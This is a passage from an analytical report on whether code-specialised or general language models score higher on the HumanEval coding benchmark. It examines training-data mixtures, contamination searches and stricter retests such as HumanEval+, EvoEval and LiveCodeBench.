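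The line can't hold for models with high scores, because no model can score above 100%. Once a model with 25% code scores above about 38%, a model with only code can't score 2.6 times as much. The line comes from models that scored far below this limit. It also describes an average of two benchmarks on which models can rank differently, so it might not hold for HumanEval alone.

Extra code also helps less when a model already has a lot of it. With 200 billion training tokens in total, raising the code share from 25% to 50% doubles the code from 50 billion to 100 billion tokens. Llama 3 was already trained on about 2,650 billion tokens of code. By one of the formulas Luo and colleagues fitted, doubling 2,500 billion tokens of code would reduce a model's prediction error by less than a third as much as doubling 50 billion. This again extends the formula far beyond the amounts they tested.

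Larger experiments show a weaker effect of code share. When Hui and colleagues tested mixtures for Qwen2.5-Coder, pure code scored only 3% higher on coding than a mixture with 70% code, whereas Aryabumi and colleagues' trend line would predict a gap of about a third. A mixture with 85% code did worst, five points below the one with 70%, so something other than code share must have affected the scores. Hui and colleagues suggest that text and mathematics help coding only when their share is above a certain threshold, but chance could also explain this. These models were also trained from a general model that could already program.

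Infosys, an Indian technology company, chose a similar mixture for Mify-Coder, a model with 2.5 billion parameters. *State-of-the-Art Small Language Coder Model* (2025) reports that experiments led to a mixture of 78% code, 12% text and 10% mathematics. This is weak evidence about which mixture gives the highest HumanEval score, because the developers also wanted the model to be good at mathematics and language, and they had studied Qwen2.5-Coder's approach.

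Luo and colleagues, however, found that code models need more data for their size than models of ordinary language do. With a fixed amount of compute, a model trained on 150 tokens per parameter did better than one trained on 20, the usual recommendation for ordinary text. The largest Llama 3 model had fewer than seven tokens of code per parameter, so a model that size might still learn a lot from more code, although the gain may not show up on short functions like HumanEval's.

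In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) trained a statistical model to predict the benchmark scores of 92 open base models, released between 2019 and 2024, from each model's size, design and data, including its share of code. Code shares above roughly 20–25% were associated with higher HumanEval scores but lower scores on language tasks, and 15–25% seemed the best compromise. Aryabumi and colleagues reached a similar figure for general models, which had the highest average score on language and knowledge tasks with 25% code.

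But code share is far from a complete explanation. When Liu and colleagues predicted HumanEval scores from model size and number of training tokens alone, their predictions were off by 8.1 points on average. Adding code share and other features reduced the error only to 6.9 points. Few of the models they studied had more than 50 billion parameters. Developers who use a lot of code are also likely to select it more carefully, which could itself raise scores.

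### Better code in the same amount of data

The type of code can matter as much as the share. Aryabumi and colleagues trained several models entirely on code and replaced part of the usual mixture with something else:

| Replacement | Share of data | Change in coding score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Synthetic Python problems with verified solutions | 10% | +44.9% |
| GitHub issues, Stack Exchange threads and notebooks | 15% | −9.4% |
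| Markup such as HTML | 20% | −15.7% |

The changes are relative to the score of a model trained only on ordinary code. Both benchmarks test Python, which probably explains why replacing some of the code with markup lowered the score. The synthetic data had only 3.2 billion tokens, so the model must have gone through it about six times to fill a tenth of its training. Part of the gain probably comes from the data's resemblance to the benchmarks, since it consists of Python problems with solutions. The data is private, so outsiders can't check how close the resemblance is.

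Code in other programming languages may be a useful substitute when a language has little data. *Scaling Laws for Code: Every Programming Language Matters* (2025) compared training twice on 64 billion tokens of one language with training on them once and adding 64 billion tokens of another. Adding the second language worked better than repetition for most languages with little code. This may not apply to HumanEval, which tests Python, a language with plenty of code.

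In *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code*, Fujii, Tajima and colleagues (2025) improved existing code instead of collecting more. They discarded Python files with syntax errors or poor style, then had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model rewrite the rest. The model first improved the names and structure, then made each piece work on its own and replaced inefficient methods. To test the result, they trained Llama-3.1-8B on another 50 billion tokens, of which 16% was code.

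The model scored 17 points higher on HumanEval pass@1 with the rewritten code than with Stack-Edu, a collection that other researchers had filtered for educational value. The code share and total number of tokens were the same. Most of the improvement came from the rewriting steps, and each filtering step added much less. The rewritten code probably looks more like HumanEval's self-contained functions, much like the data OpenAI used for Codex-S. It may also contain some of the programming knowledge of the larger model that rewrote it.

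Rubin (2026), in *Conditional Transfer from Controlled Pretraining Mixtures to Code*, kept 70% of the data as ordinary Python and varied the other 30%. One ingredient was OpenCodeInstruct, a collection of programming requests with solutions. Another was a set of 12 artificial tasks, such as predicting the output of a tiny program or finding a route through a maze. The models were small, using about 180 million parameters for each token. Rubin briefly fine-tuned all of them on OpenCodeInstruct, then generated 20 programs for each HumanEval problem:

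| OpenCodeInstruct, share of the varied part | Artificial tasks, share of the varied part | Pass@20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 100% | 15.9% |
| 25% | 75% | 18.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 20.7% |
| 75% | 25% | 22.6% |
| 100% | 0% | 19.5% |

A model trained only on ordinary Python scored 16.5%. Small amounts of the artificial tasks seemed to help, but only alongside data that resembled the benchmark. The differences are small, though. With 20 programs per problem, pass@20 is the share of problems that the model solved at least once. The best mixture solved 37 problems and pure OpenCodeInstruct solved 32. Rubin also reports the best of ten checkpoints for each model, which raises the scores by up to 1.6 points. For three other mixtures, Rubin calculated 95% intervals for the gain over ordinary Python, and all three included zero.

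Rubin then let an algorithm choose the mixture during training. It favoured the data estimated to reduce prediction error most in the short term. In all three runs of 60,000 steps, it cut OpenCodeInstruct to less than 2% of the varied part of the mixture, and the models scored 2.4 to 11 points lower than those trained on the corresponding fixed mixtures. A mixture that quickly reduces prediction error can therefore be a poor choice for HumanEval, which is a reason to be cautious about applying Luo and colleagues' curves to pass@1.

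## Searches for HumanEval solutions in training data

Training on problems that resemble HumanEval's can raise a model's score, as it did for Codex-S. If the training data contains answers to the actual HumanEval problems, which researchers call contamination, the score may partly measure memorisation. Contamination could distort the comparison in either direction. Memorised answers would inflate a general model's score, but a code-specialised model usually trains on more code, so its training data has more chances to include the answers.

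### How solutions get into training data

The simplest way for HumanEval solutions to get into training data is through copies of the benchmark, which is small and public and which many programmers keep in their own projects. For *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets* (2024), Matton, Sherborne and colleagues searched GitHub for all 164 prompts. Each appeared at least 43 times, with a median of 99. Many of the hits were exact duplicates, which suggests that people had copied the whole dataset.

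Training data can also contain solutions that were not copied from HumanEval, because many of the problems are common exercises. One asks for the sum of two numbers, and the reference solution is `return x + y`. Gao and colleagues assembled the Pile before OpenAI released HumanEval, so any solutions it contains were written for another purpose.

Synthetic data is a third way for HumanEval solutions to enter training data. Developers often have a language model write programming problems and answers, then train another model on them. If the first model has memorised parts of HumanEval, it may reproduce them. Matton and colleagues at the AI company Cohere added one such collection, evol-instruct, to the fine-tuning data of their Command R model. Its HumanEval score rose by 9 points and its MBPP score by 2, but its score on a set of new, harder problems stayed the same. This doesn't prove that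 evol-instruct contains copies, because there are only so many short, self-contained programming problems, and a collection of 110,000 may cover most of them.

Matton and colleagues also suggest that HumanEval problems can leak when outside testers send them to a company's model, because the company may later turn a sample of its users' requests into training data. Finally, a developer who saves many versions of a model and releases the one with the highest HumanEval score is fitting the model to the test, even if the training data is clean.

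### Why filters miss altered copies

Most developers try to remove benchmark problems before training. The usual filter discards training text that shares a long enough n-gram, a run of n consecutive words or tokens, with a test problem. According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (2024), OpenAI checked GPT-3 for shared 13-grams and GPT-4 for shared 50-character strings.

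These filters are fast, but on code they have the same weakness as BLEU, because two programs can do the same job while sharing almost no text. Renaming a single variable breaks every matching run of text that contains it.

Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, measured how well contamination filters detect altered copies of HumanEval problems. They had a language model rewrite the problems with different names, coding styles and methods, and also translated them into other programming languages. A filter that looked for 10-gram overlaps caught every exact copy but none of the altered ones.

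They then fine-tuned two Code Llama models on different versions of the test set and scored them on the original problems:

| Fine-tuning data | Code Llama 7B | Code Llama 13B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 32.9% | 36.0% |
| Problems translated into C | 45.7% | 48.2% |
| Problems translated into five languages | 59.8% | 67.1% |
| Problems rewritten in Python | 67.7% | 81.1% |
| Exact test problems | 100% | 100% |

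After fine-tuning on the rewritten problems, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 14 points higher than GPT-4's reported 67.0%. Its fine-tuning data contained only versions of the test, which is far more exposure than a model would get by accident. In ordinary pretraining, a few copies are scattered among billions of other tokens. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment closer to this, in which researchers trained models from scratch on contaminated data and found modest gains. Those models had only 124 million parameters, though, and larger models memorise more.

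To find altered copies in real datasets, Yang and colleagues first picked out the training examples most similar to each test problem, then asked GPT-4 whether any was a reworded version of it. On their own altered copies, this method made almost no mistakes. They applied it to samples of several collections:

| Training data | Problems with a reworded version | Share of HumanEval |
| --- | --- | --- |
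| The Stack (4 GB sample) | 31 | 18.9% |
| StarCoder's training data (2.4 GB sample) | 26 | 15.9% |
| CodeAlpaca (synthetic) | 21 | 12.8% |
| RedPajama (16 GB sample of its GitHub code) | 14 | 8.5% |

RedPajama is an open imitation of the data behind LLaMA, so the last row suggests that general models are trained on such code too. The samples cover only part of each large collection, and the full collections probably contain more. But some code counted as "reworded" may have been written independently of HumanEval. One RedPajama example converts a number to another base, as a HumanEval problem does, but it works differently and handles bases up to 16.

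### A search of The Pile and The Stack

In *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024) looked for HumanEval's reference solutions in the GitHub part of The Pile and in 60 GB of Python from The Stack. This is the most relevant search for this comparison because it covers both general and code-specialised models.

They began by comparing text. For each solution, they slid a window of the same length through the training data one character at a time. At each position they calculated the edit distance, the number of characters one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. They converted this to a similarity score, with 100 for identical text, and kept the 500 most similar passages for each solution.

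They then compared those 500 passages with the solution using Dolos, a tool teachers use to detect plagiarism in students' code. Dolos converts each program into a syntax tree, a diagram of its structure that ignores variable names and spacing, and measures how much structure two programs share. It is too slow to run on all the training data. By one estimate in the paper, searching just The Stack's Python files for MBPP solutions would take 520,000 processor-hours.

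The final score for each passage is the higher of its text and structure scores. The two measures detect different kinds of copy. In one pair of MBPP examples, the programs had the same structure but different names, and scored 79 on text and 93 on structure. In another, the copy was almost entirely commented out, so it scored 91 on text and 0 on structure. Neither measure would detect a solution rewritten so heavily that its text never reached the top 500.

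A score of 100 on either measure counts as a perfect match. Of the 164 solutions, 20 (12.2%) have a perfect match in The Pile and 31 (18.9%) have one in The Stack. Riddell and colleagues then recalculated the models' scores without the matched problems. The general models CodeGen-NL (from CodeGen's first training stage) and Pythia were trained on The Pile, and StarCoderBase was trained on The Stack.

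| Model | Kind | All problems | Without perfect matches | Without matches above 90 | Without matches above 80 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| StarCoderBase 15.5B | code-specialised | 30.5% | 22.6% | 15.2% | 20.0% |
| CodeGen-NL 16B | general | 14.6% | 8.3% | 5.8% | 3.5% |
| Pythia 12B | general | 9.8% | 4.2% | 2.9% | 1.7% |

Removing only the perfect matches lowers StarCoderBase's score by 26%, CodeGen-NL's by 43% and Pythia's by 57%. At the loosest threshold for a match, the scores fall by 34%, 76% and 83%. The general models therefore seem to rely more on having seen similar code. Yet StarCoderBase's lead over CodeGen-NL falls only from 15.9 points to 14.3 when the perfect matches are removed, so matching solutions don't explain why the specialist scores higher.

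### Whether the general models really relied on memory

These comparisons use different problems for different models because the two collections contain different solutions. Riddell and colleagues also scored StarCoderBase without the 20 problems matched in The Pile, so the models can be compared on the same 144 problems. StarCoderBase scores 23.6% on them and CodeGen-NL 8.3%, a gap of 15.3 points, which is almost the same as on the full benchmark.

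The difference in relative losses also remains on these problems, but the numbers are small. CodeGen-NL solved 24 problems, including 12 of the 20 with a match in The Pile. StarCoderBase solved 50, including 16 of those 20. A difference this large could have arisen by chance even if the two models had relied equally on these problems.

A more serious difficulty is that the matched problems may be easier. Problems with very short, standard solutions are more likely both to have a match in the training data and to be solved by a weak model. Removing easy problems therefore reduces a weak model's score by a larger fraction than a strong model's, even if neither has seen the solutions.

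Sixteen problems have a perfect match in both The Pile and The Stack, 15 only in The Stack and four only in The Pile. The published percentages imply that StarCoderBase solved at least 12 of the first 16 but only four to eight of the 15, although it was trained on matching code for both groups. Problems with solutions in both collections are probably common exercises, so its better results on them suggest that difficulty matters. However, even four of 15 is a higher rate than the 20–23% it managed on problems with no perfect match in either collection.

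MBPP allows a better controlled test. The Stack contains matches for 104 of the 500 MBPP test problems, but only two of those also have a match in The Pile. CodeGen-NL, which hadn't been trained on The Stack, scored 11.5% on the 104 problems and 19.6% on the whole set, so the 104 were harder than average for that model. StarCoderBase, which had been trained on The Stack, scored 71.2% on them and 33.8% on the rest. This is good evidence that exposure to matching code can raise a score substantially. Riddell and colleagues conclude that the effect is independent of difficulty. The same test can't be done on HumanEval because the matches in the two collections overlap too much.

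### How similar the matches are

Converting the percentages into numbers of problems shows how success varies with similarity. Each cell gives the number solved and the number of problems in the group:

| Similarity of the closest match | StarCoderBase 15.5B | CodeGen-NL 16B | Pythia 12B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 20 of 31 | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Above 90, below 100 | 15 of 34 | 4 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
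| Above 80, up to 90 | 3 of 39 | 4 of 23 | 2 of 23 |
| 80 or below | 12 of 60 | 4 of 115 | 2 of 115 |

The general models solved very little without a close match. Of CodeGen-NL's 24 successes, 20 were on the 30% of problems with a match above 80. StarCoderBase did much better on problems with no match above 80, solving a fifth of them. This fits the idea that a model trained on a lot of code can combine what it has learned in new ways, while one trained on little code mostly reproduces short, familiar functions.

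StarCoderBase solved only three of the 39 problems with a closest match between 80 and 90, fewer than its results on less similar problems would suggest, so its score rises from 15.2% to 20.0% at the loosest threshold. Matches in this range may help little. *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* (Liu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) uses the same text measure to check its training data and prints a pair of functions that score 80. One tests whether a word has an even number of letters, and the other tests whether a collection is empty. They share little beyond an `if` statement that returns `True` or `False`.

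Even a score of 100 doesn't guarantee that a passage solves the problem, because Dolos ignores names. One of the perfect matches in The Pile is for the cipher problem that Codex almost never solved. The reference solution applies the encoding function twice, while the matching passage applies one function to the result of another and has nothing to do with the cipher.

Riddell and colleagues list 18 HumanEval problems with ten or more perfect matches in The Stack and print an example for each. Only about five of the examples plainly do what the problem asks, such as returning the length of a string or squaring a number. For the problem of counting sevens among certain multiples, the example is a version of FizzBuzz, a popular beginners' exercise. Riddell and colleagues acknowledge that their search returns false positives. They also note that it can miss real solutions, because it looks for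 only one answer to each problem and covers only part of the training data.

The search also leaves out the problem descriptions. A model has to work out what code to write from HumanEval's English prompts, but a matching line in the training data may have had a different description or none. Riddell and colleagues found MBPP problems that StarCoderBase failed despite ten or more matches in its training data. In one, the model had to add up n, n − 2, n − 4 and so on, but its function added up all the numbers below n, so it may have misunderstood the request.

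The search therefore detects more than cheating. A model that learns from ordinary Python that `len` gives the length of a string, and later uses it correctly, has learned to program in the usual way. The Pile's matches must all be of this kind, because nobody could have copied them from HumanEval. For CodeGen-NL and Pythia, these matches are better evidence of how simple some of the problems are than of leaked test answers.

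### Developers' own checks

Developers of general models have often reported that contamination made little difference. *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says that OpenAI checked all of HumanEval against GPT-4's pretraining data, but for the other benchmarks checked a sample of 1,000 questions. OpenAI took three random 50-character strings from each problem and counted the problem as contaminated if any of them appeared in the data. This flagged 25% of HumanEval, but OpenAI concluded that contamination had very little effect on its results overall. Meta found no effect on Llama 2's HumanEval results. Google's published check for PaLM covered ten language benchmarks and no programming ones.

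Singh and colleagues, some of whom worked at Meta, argue that checks like these underestimate the effect of contamination. The usual method compares a model's score on the whole benchmark with its score on the problems that appear clean. If the filter misses many contaminated problems, they raise the score of the supposedly clean group, so the difference looks small.

They tried four ways of measuring overlap on 13 benchmarks, with LLaMA and Pythia models. The most useful measure for HumanEval was the length of the longest run of tokens that a problem shares with the training data, divided by the length of the problem. For each model, they chose the cut-off that gave the most statistically significant difference. For HumanEval it was about 10%, so a problem counted as contaminated if a single matching passage in the training data covered at least about a tenth of it.

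By this method, contamination raised the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model's HumanEval score by about 18 points. Its published score is 23.7%, so it would score only about 6% on clean problems. That would change the comparison considerably, since LLaMA was one of the best general models of early 2023. The estimated gains for the Pythia models were much smaller. Singh and colleagues found that larger models generally benefit more from the same amount of contamination.

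The 18-point figure is probably too high as an estimate of memorised answers. Choosing the cut-off that gives the clearest difference tends to produce large estimates. The measure also depends on length, because a shared run of 20 tokens makes up a fifth of a 100-token problem but only a fifteenth of a 300-token one. Longer problems are therefore more likely to count as clean, and they may well be harder. Singh and colleagues accept that their results are correlations, and that only retraining a model without the contaminated text would show what that text contributed.

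In the reverse experiment, Google deliberately trained Gemini 1.5 on reformatted HumanEval problems. Singh and colleagues list the gain as 14.6 points. Like the Code Llama experiment, this shows the effect of concentrated exposure, but not how much a model gains from stray copies in pretraining data.

### Looking for copied solutions in what models write

Outsiders can't search the training data of models such as GPT-3.5, but they can check whether the programs these models write look like HumanEval's reference solutions. Siddiq, Dristi and colleagues (2024) did this in *The Fault in our Stars* using NiCad, a tool that finds copied code, or clones. Type 1 clones differ only in layout and comments, type 2 clones may also have different names and values, and type 3 clones may also have some changed lines. Each type includes the ones before it.

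| Model | Temperature | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| StarCoder | 0.8 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| CodeGen-2.5 | 0.6 | 1 | 5 | 21 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.0 | 4 | 11 | 32 |

Siddiq and colleagues conclude that GPT-3.5 and CodeGen-2.5, a later code model, had trained on HumanEval solutions, and that StarCoder and two other models trained on The Stack had not. Riddell and colleagues found 31 solutions in The Stack, which seems to contradict the second conclusion, but the two studies used different methods. NiCad only recognises clones of at least five lines, and many of the matches in The Stack are a single line. A model can also train on a solution and then write a different one.

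In the same study, StarCoder scored only 3.5% on HumanEval, compared with the 33.6% that Rozière and colleagues report. GPT-3.5 scored about 25%, also well below its published figures. Whatever the cause, a model that rarely writes a correct program will rarely produce anything close to the reference solution, so the lack of clones doesn't show that StarCoder's training data was free of HumanEval solutions.

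The evidence that GPT-3.5 memorised solutions is not conclusive either. Two good programmers often write nearly the same short function, so a better model will produce more clones even without memorisation. Siddiq and colleagues also corrected errors and inconsistent formatting in the prompts and reran the models. GPT-3.5's type 3 clones rose from 32 to 42, whereas one would expect them to fall if it had been reproducing answers memorised with the original wording.

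Matton and colleagues tested for memorisation more directly by giving an unnamed commercial system parts of HumanEval prompts that left out information needed to solve the problem. In the examples they print, the system still wrote the exact reference solution, which a skilled programmer couldn't do without knowing the test. The examples show that at least one commercial system had memorised some answers, but not how much this raised its score.

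### Evidence from other programming languages

Cassano and colleagues judge that leaked Python solutions had a negligible effect on the HumanEval score of a later version of Codex, whose training data OpenAI had not disclosed. They translated the benchmark's prompts and tests into 18 other programming languages. The model scored 45.9% in Python and 2.3 points more in JavaScript, a difference that could easily be chance. It also scored above 40% in eight other languages, including C++, Java and Rust. The translated problems were new, so the model can't have memorised answers to them. If leaked solutions had raised its Python score much, it should have done clearly better in Python than in the other languages.

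This is good evidence that the model wasn't just reproducing memorised Python text, but weaker evidence that leaked solutions didn't help, because learning a solution in one language can help a model solve the problem in another. When Yang and colleagues trained Code Llama on HumanEval problems translated into C, its Python score rose by about 12 points. Learning the Python answers might similarly raise a model's JavaScript score as well as its Python score, which would hide the contamination.

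The argument also covers only Codex. Of the two other code models that Cassano and colleagues tested, InCoder did significantly worse in every other language than in Python. That could be a sign of contamination, but about a third of InCoder's code was Python, so it may just have learned Python better. They didn't test any general models, so it is unclear whether LLaMA or PaLM would have done equally well on translated problems. Llama 2 70B and StarCoderBase both score five to six points lower on average in other languages than in Python, so by this measure neither appears to have benefited much more than the other from leaked Python answers.

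## Retests on stricter and newer problems, and the ceiling of HumanEval

A search of training data shows which answers a model may have seen, but not how well it would do without them. Researchers have tested this more directly by running models' programs on extra inputs and by giving models altered or newer problems. If weak tests or memorised answers had helped one kind of model more than the other, that kind's scores should fall more in these retests.

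### More tests for the same problems

Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, introduced EvalPlus, a system that generates extra tests for existing benchmarks, and used it to build HumanEval+. This version keeps the 164 problems but raises the average number of tests per problem from 9.6 to 764. (The figure of 9.6 is higher than the 7.7 that Chen and colleagues report, probably because it includes more than 100 random checks in each of four problems.)

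EvalPlus first prompts ChatGPT with the reference solution and some existing inputs to write new inputs that might expose bugs. This gives about 30 per problem. It then makes small random changes to them, such as adding 1 to a number, repeating an item in a list or deleting part of a string. It keeps the valid results and changes some of them again, until it has about 1,000 more inputs per problem. For 83 problems, Liu and colleagues also wrote conditions that inputs must meet, such as n > 0, because the problem descriptions don't specify what should happen otherwise. Finally, EvalPlus runs the model's program and a reference solution on every input and compares the outputs.

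One problem asks for the elements that two lists have in common, sorted and without repeats. ChatGPT's program sorted them correctly but then turned the result into a set in its last line. Here is the same mistake in a shorter program:

```python
def in_both(a, b):
    found = sorted(set(a) & set(b))
    return list(set(found))
```

A Python set doesn't keep its items in sorted order, but the numbers in the original tests happen to come out sorted. Given [5, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2], the program correctly returns [2, 3]. In one HumanEval+ test, both input lists are [6, 8, 1], and the program fails because in the standard version of Python it returns [8, 1, 6] instead of [1, 6, 8].

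Nearly every model scored lower with the extra tests. These are pass@1 scores with greedy decoding:

| Model | Kind | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | Relative fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | general | 88.4% | 76.2% | 14% |
| ChatGPT | general | 73.2% | 63.4% | 13% |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama 34B | code-specialised | 73.2% | 64.6% | 12% |
| Phind-CodeLlama 34B | code-specialised | 71.3% | 67.1% | 6% |
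| Code Llama 34B | code-specialised | 51.8% | 42.7% | 18% |
| StarCoder 15B | code-specialised | 34.1% | 29.3% | 14% |
| Mistral 7B | general | 28.7% | 23.8% | 17% |
| GPT-J 6B | general | 12.2% | 10.4% | 15% |
| PolyCoder 2.7B | code-specialised | 6.1% | 5.5% | 10% |

Scores fell by 6% to 18% for the code-specialised models and by 13% to 17% for the general models, so weak tests don't seem to have favoured either kind.

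Liu and colleagues emphasise that the extra tests change the ranking. WizardCoder and Phind, two fine-tuned versions of Code Llama, do no better than ChatGPT on HumanEval but overtake it on HumanEval+. With greedy decoding, WizardCoder leads by only two problems, and with random sampling it falls behind, scoring 54.5% on HumanEval+ against ChatGPT's 62.5%. Phind leads by six problems with greedy decoding, but with sampling it was already ahead of ChatGPT on the original tests. These results are weak evidence that HumanEval had ranked specialists too low.

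### Errors in the benchmark

To compare outputs, EvalPlus needs reference solutions that are right, and Liu and colleagues found faults in 18 of the originals, or 11%. Ten had wrong logic, five mishandled unusual inputs such as an empty list, and three were very slow. One was supposed to check whether a date is valid. It contained this condition for rejecting dates in 30-day months:

```python
month in [4, 6, 9, 11] and day < 1 or day > 30
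```

Python evaluates `and` before `or`, so the condition rejects the 31st of any month, including 31 December. None of the original tests caught this.

HumanEval judges programs by its tests, so a faulty reference solution doesn't by itself limit a model's score. A correct date function, for example, also passes the original tests. Wrong tests are more serious because they fail correct programs. According to *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024), several HumanEval problems have wrong tests and ambiguous descriptions that penalise reasonable answers. Each such problem lowers the score a perfect programmer could expect by 0.6 points, so five would lower it to 97%. A model could still score higher by guessing which outputs the tests accept or by having memorised the answers, so the last few points may not measure programming ability.

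HumanEval+ has not removed every testing difficulty. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) excludes problem 32 because the reference solution failed the extended tests in the researchers' own setup. In *DevIntent* (2026), researchers wrote new tests for 49 of the problems but had to drop one test for problem 18 because there is no agreed way to count occurrences of an empty string.

### A narrow and easy set of problems

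A correct solution that a model has memorised will still pass when more tests are added. Some recent base models can recite large parts of the benchmark. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) counts a problem as leaked if the model writes out its full description and reference solution. By this measure, MiMo-V2.5 leaks 73.8% of HumanEval and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 9.1%. ERNIE-5.5-Flash solved problem 66 and then continued through problems 67 to 70 in order.

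Even if a model hasn't memorised the problems, a high score may be weak evidence of skill at harder programming. For *PythonSaga* (2024), Yadav, Beniwal and Singh asked five postgraduate computer science students to rate each HumanEval problem and name the main programming concept it requires. By majority vote, 84.8% of the problems were easy, 14.6% medium and 0.6% (a single problem) hard. Five concepts, such as mathematics and basic data structures, accounted for 72.1% of the problems. Fourteen concepts on the researchers' list didn't appear, including trees, graphs and linked lists. The ratings are subjective, but all five students agreed on 39% of the problems, and four of the five on another 29%. *MHPP* (2024) also finds the mix of problem types unbalanced.

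Yadav and colleagues then wrote 185 problems of their own, with about five for each concept and 80% of them medium or hard. They took tasks from programming-practice websites and rewrote them as everyday stories. For example, finding the longest stretch of text without a repeated character became a question about brands in a row of cars. GPT-4 had a pass@1 of 12.4% and GPT-3.5 had 7.2%. The smaller models scored close together, with the general Llama 3 8B at 3.7% and the code-specialised DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B at 3.4%.

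Those scores are so low that the problems probably contain errors. Yadav and colleagues print one problem in full, and its reference solution would fail one of the problem's own tests. The test expects "No, it is possible", but the solution returns "No, it is not possible". They also report that no model solved any problem in the basic data structures category, which is hard to believe of GPT-4. Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 sometimes replied with explanations instead of code, which lowers their scores for a reason other than programming ability. The paper's analysis of HumanEval's problems is more convincing than its new benchmark.

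### Rewritten problems

For a closer comparison with HumanEval, Xia, Deng and Zhang (2024), in *Top Leaderboard Ranking = Top Coding Proficiency, Always?*, had GPT-4 rewrite its problems. In their benchmark, EvoEval, five sets of 100 problems change the task. GPT-4 made problems harder, turned them into unusual stories, altered a detail, merged two problems, or added helper functions that the model could use. For example, a problem about counting vowels became one about counting only lowercase vowels. GPT-4 also wrote the solutions and tests, and the researchers checked every problem by hand.

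Across 51 models, scores were an average of 39.4% lower than on HumanEval. They fell by 78% on merged problems, 59% on harder ones and 50% on problems told as stories, but only 5% on problems with an altered detail. The 5% understates the effect of altering a detail, because the 100 original problems used for that set were easier than average. Compared with their scores on those 100 originals, models scored 24% lower on the altered versions, although these were about as difficult.

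The averages below leave out HumanEval itself. Xia and colleagues' published range of 19.6% to 47.7% appears to include it in each model's new average, which makes the falls look smaller. All the models are instruction-tuned:

| Model | Kind | HumanEval | Average of the five altered sets | Relative fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | general | 82.3% | 63.0% | 23% |
| Claude 3 | general | 82.3% | 59.0% | 28% |
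| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | code-specialised | 78.0% | 51.6% | 34% |
| ChatGPT | general | 76.8% | 48.4% | 37% |
| Magicoder 6.7B | code-specialised | 76.8% | 44.6% | 42% |
| Qwen1.5 72B | general | 67.1% | 37.0% | 45% |
| Claude 2 | general | 66.5% | 42.2% | 37% |
| Code Llama 70B | code-specialised | 66.5% | 44.0% | 34% |

The scores of the strongest general models fell least. GPT-4 may have had an advantage because it wrote the problems, but Claude 3 wrote none of them and its score also fell relatively little. Further down the table, there is no consistent difference between general and code-specialised models. ChatGPT's and Claude 2's scores each fell slightly more than that of a specialised model with a similar HumanEval score, and the score of Qwen1.5, a general model, fell most.

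Instruction tuning seems to affect retest results more than specialisation does. Xia and colleagues also reworded all 164 problems without changing their meaning, producing a longer and a shorter version of each. Instruction-tuned models lost 3.4% of their scores on the longer versions and 4.0% on the shorter ones, while base models gained 0.5% and 2.1%. The differences are small, but they suggest that some instruction-tuned models have adapted to HumanEval's exact wording.

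*HumanEval Pro and MBPP Pro* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) extended the original problems instead of replacing them. The model must solve the original problem and then use its solution to solve a harder one. A DeepSeek model drafted the new problems and solutions. Only 64% of the solutions worked at first, so people corrected the rest until they all worked.

| Model | Kind | HumanEval | HumanEval Pro |
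| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o1-mini | general | 97.6% | 76.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, instruction-tuned | code-specialised | 92.7% | 70.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | general | 92.1% | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | general | 90.2% | 75.0% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2, instruction-tuned | code-specialised | 90.2% | 77.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, base | code-specialised | 65.9% | 61.6% |

DeepSeek-Coder-V2 scores highest on the harder problems, though it may have benefited because a related model wrote them. The Qwen specialist's score drops more than those of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. So again, neither general nor code-specialised models consistently drop more.

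In the two Qwen rows, tuning added 26.8 points on HumanEval but only 8.5 on HumanEval Pro. Yu and colleagues conclude that tuning helps less with complex problems. However, part of the HumanEval gain may only reflect the base model's trouble with the format.

Later studies try to separate memorisation from difficulty. In *Evaluating Harmful Memorization in LLM Code Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) change one central piece of a solution's logic and generate a matching description. They then look for models that do worse on the new task and still write code close to the old solution. *Learned or Memorized?* (2026) measures how sensitive models are to changes in the prompt, but all eight models it tests are code models, so it can't show whether specialised models rely on memory more than general ones do.

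### Problems published after training

*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) contains 511 problems published between May 2023 and May 2024 on the programming-contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces. Each problem is dated, so evaluators can limit a model's test to problems published after its training cutoff, which it can't have memorised.

Several models did much worse on later problems. The 33-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder base model solved about 60% of the LeetCode problems from May 2023 but almost none from September, just after its estimated training cutoff. Codestral, a code model from Mistral, scored 36.5% on problems published up to January 2024 and 28.3% on later ones. Among general models, GPT-4o's score also dropped after its cutoff, but GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 and Gemini Pro showed no drastic change.

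The monthly scores are noisy because the 235 LeetCode problems are spread over 13 months, an average of only about 18 a month. The drops occurred mainly on LeetCode, while scores on AtCoder stayed fairly steady. That fits the idea that some developers had trained models on LeetCode problems, and it makes a general loss of ability on new problems a less likely explanation.

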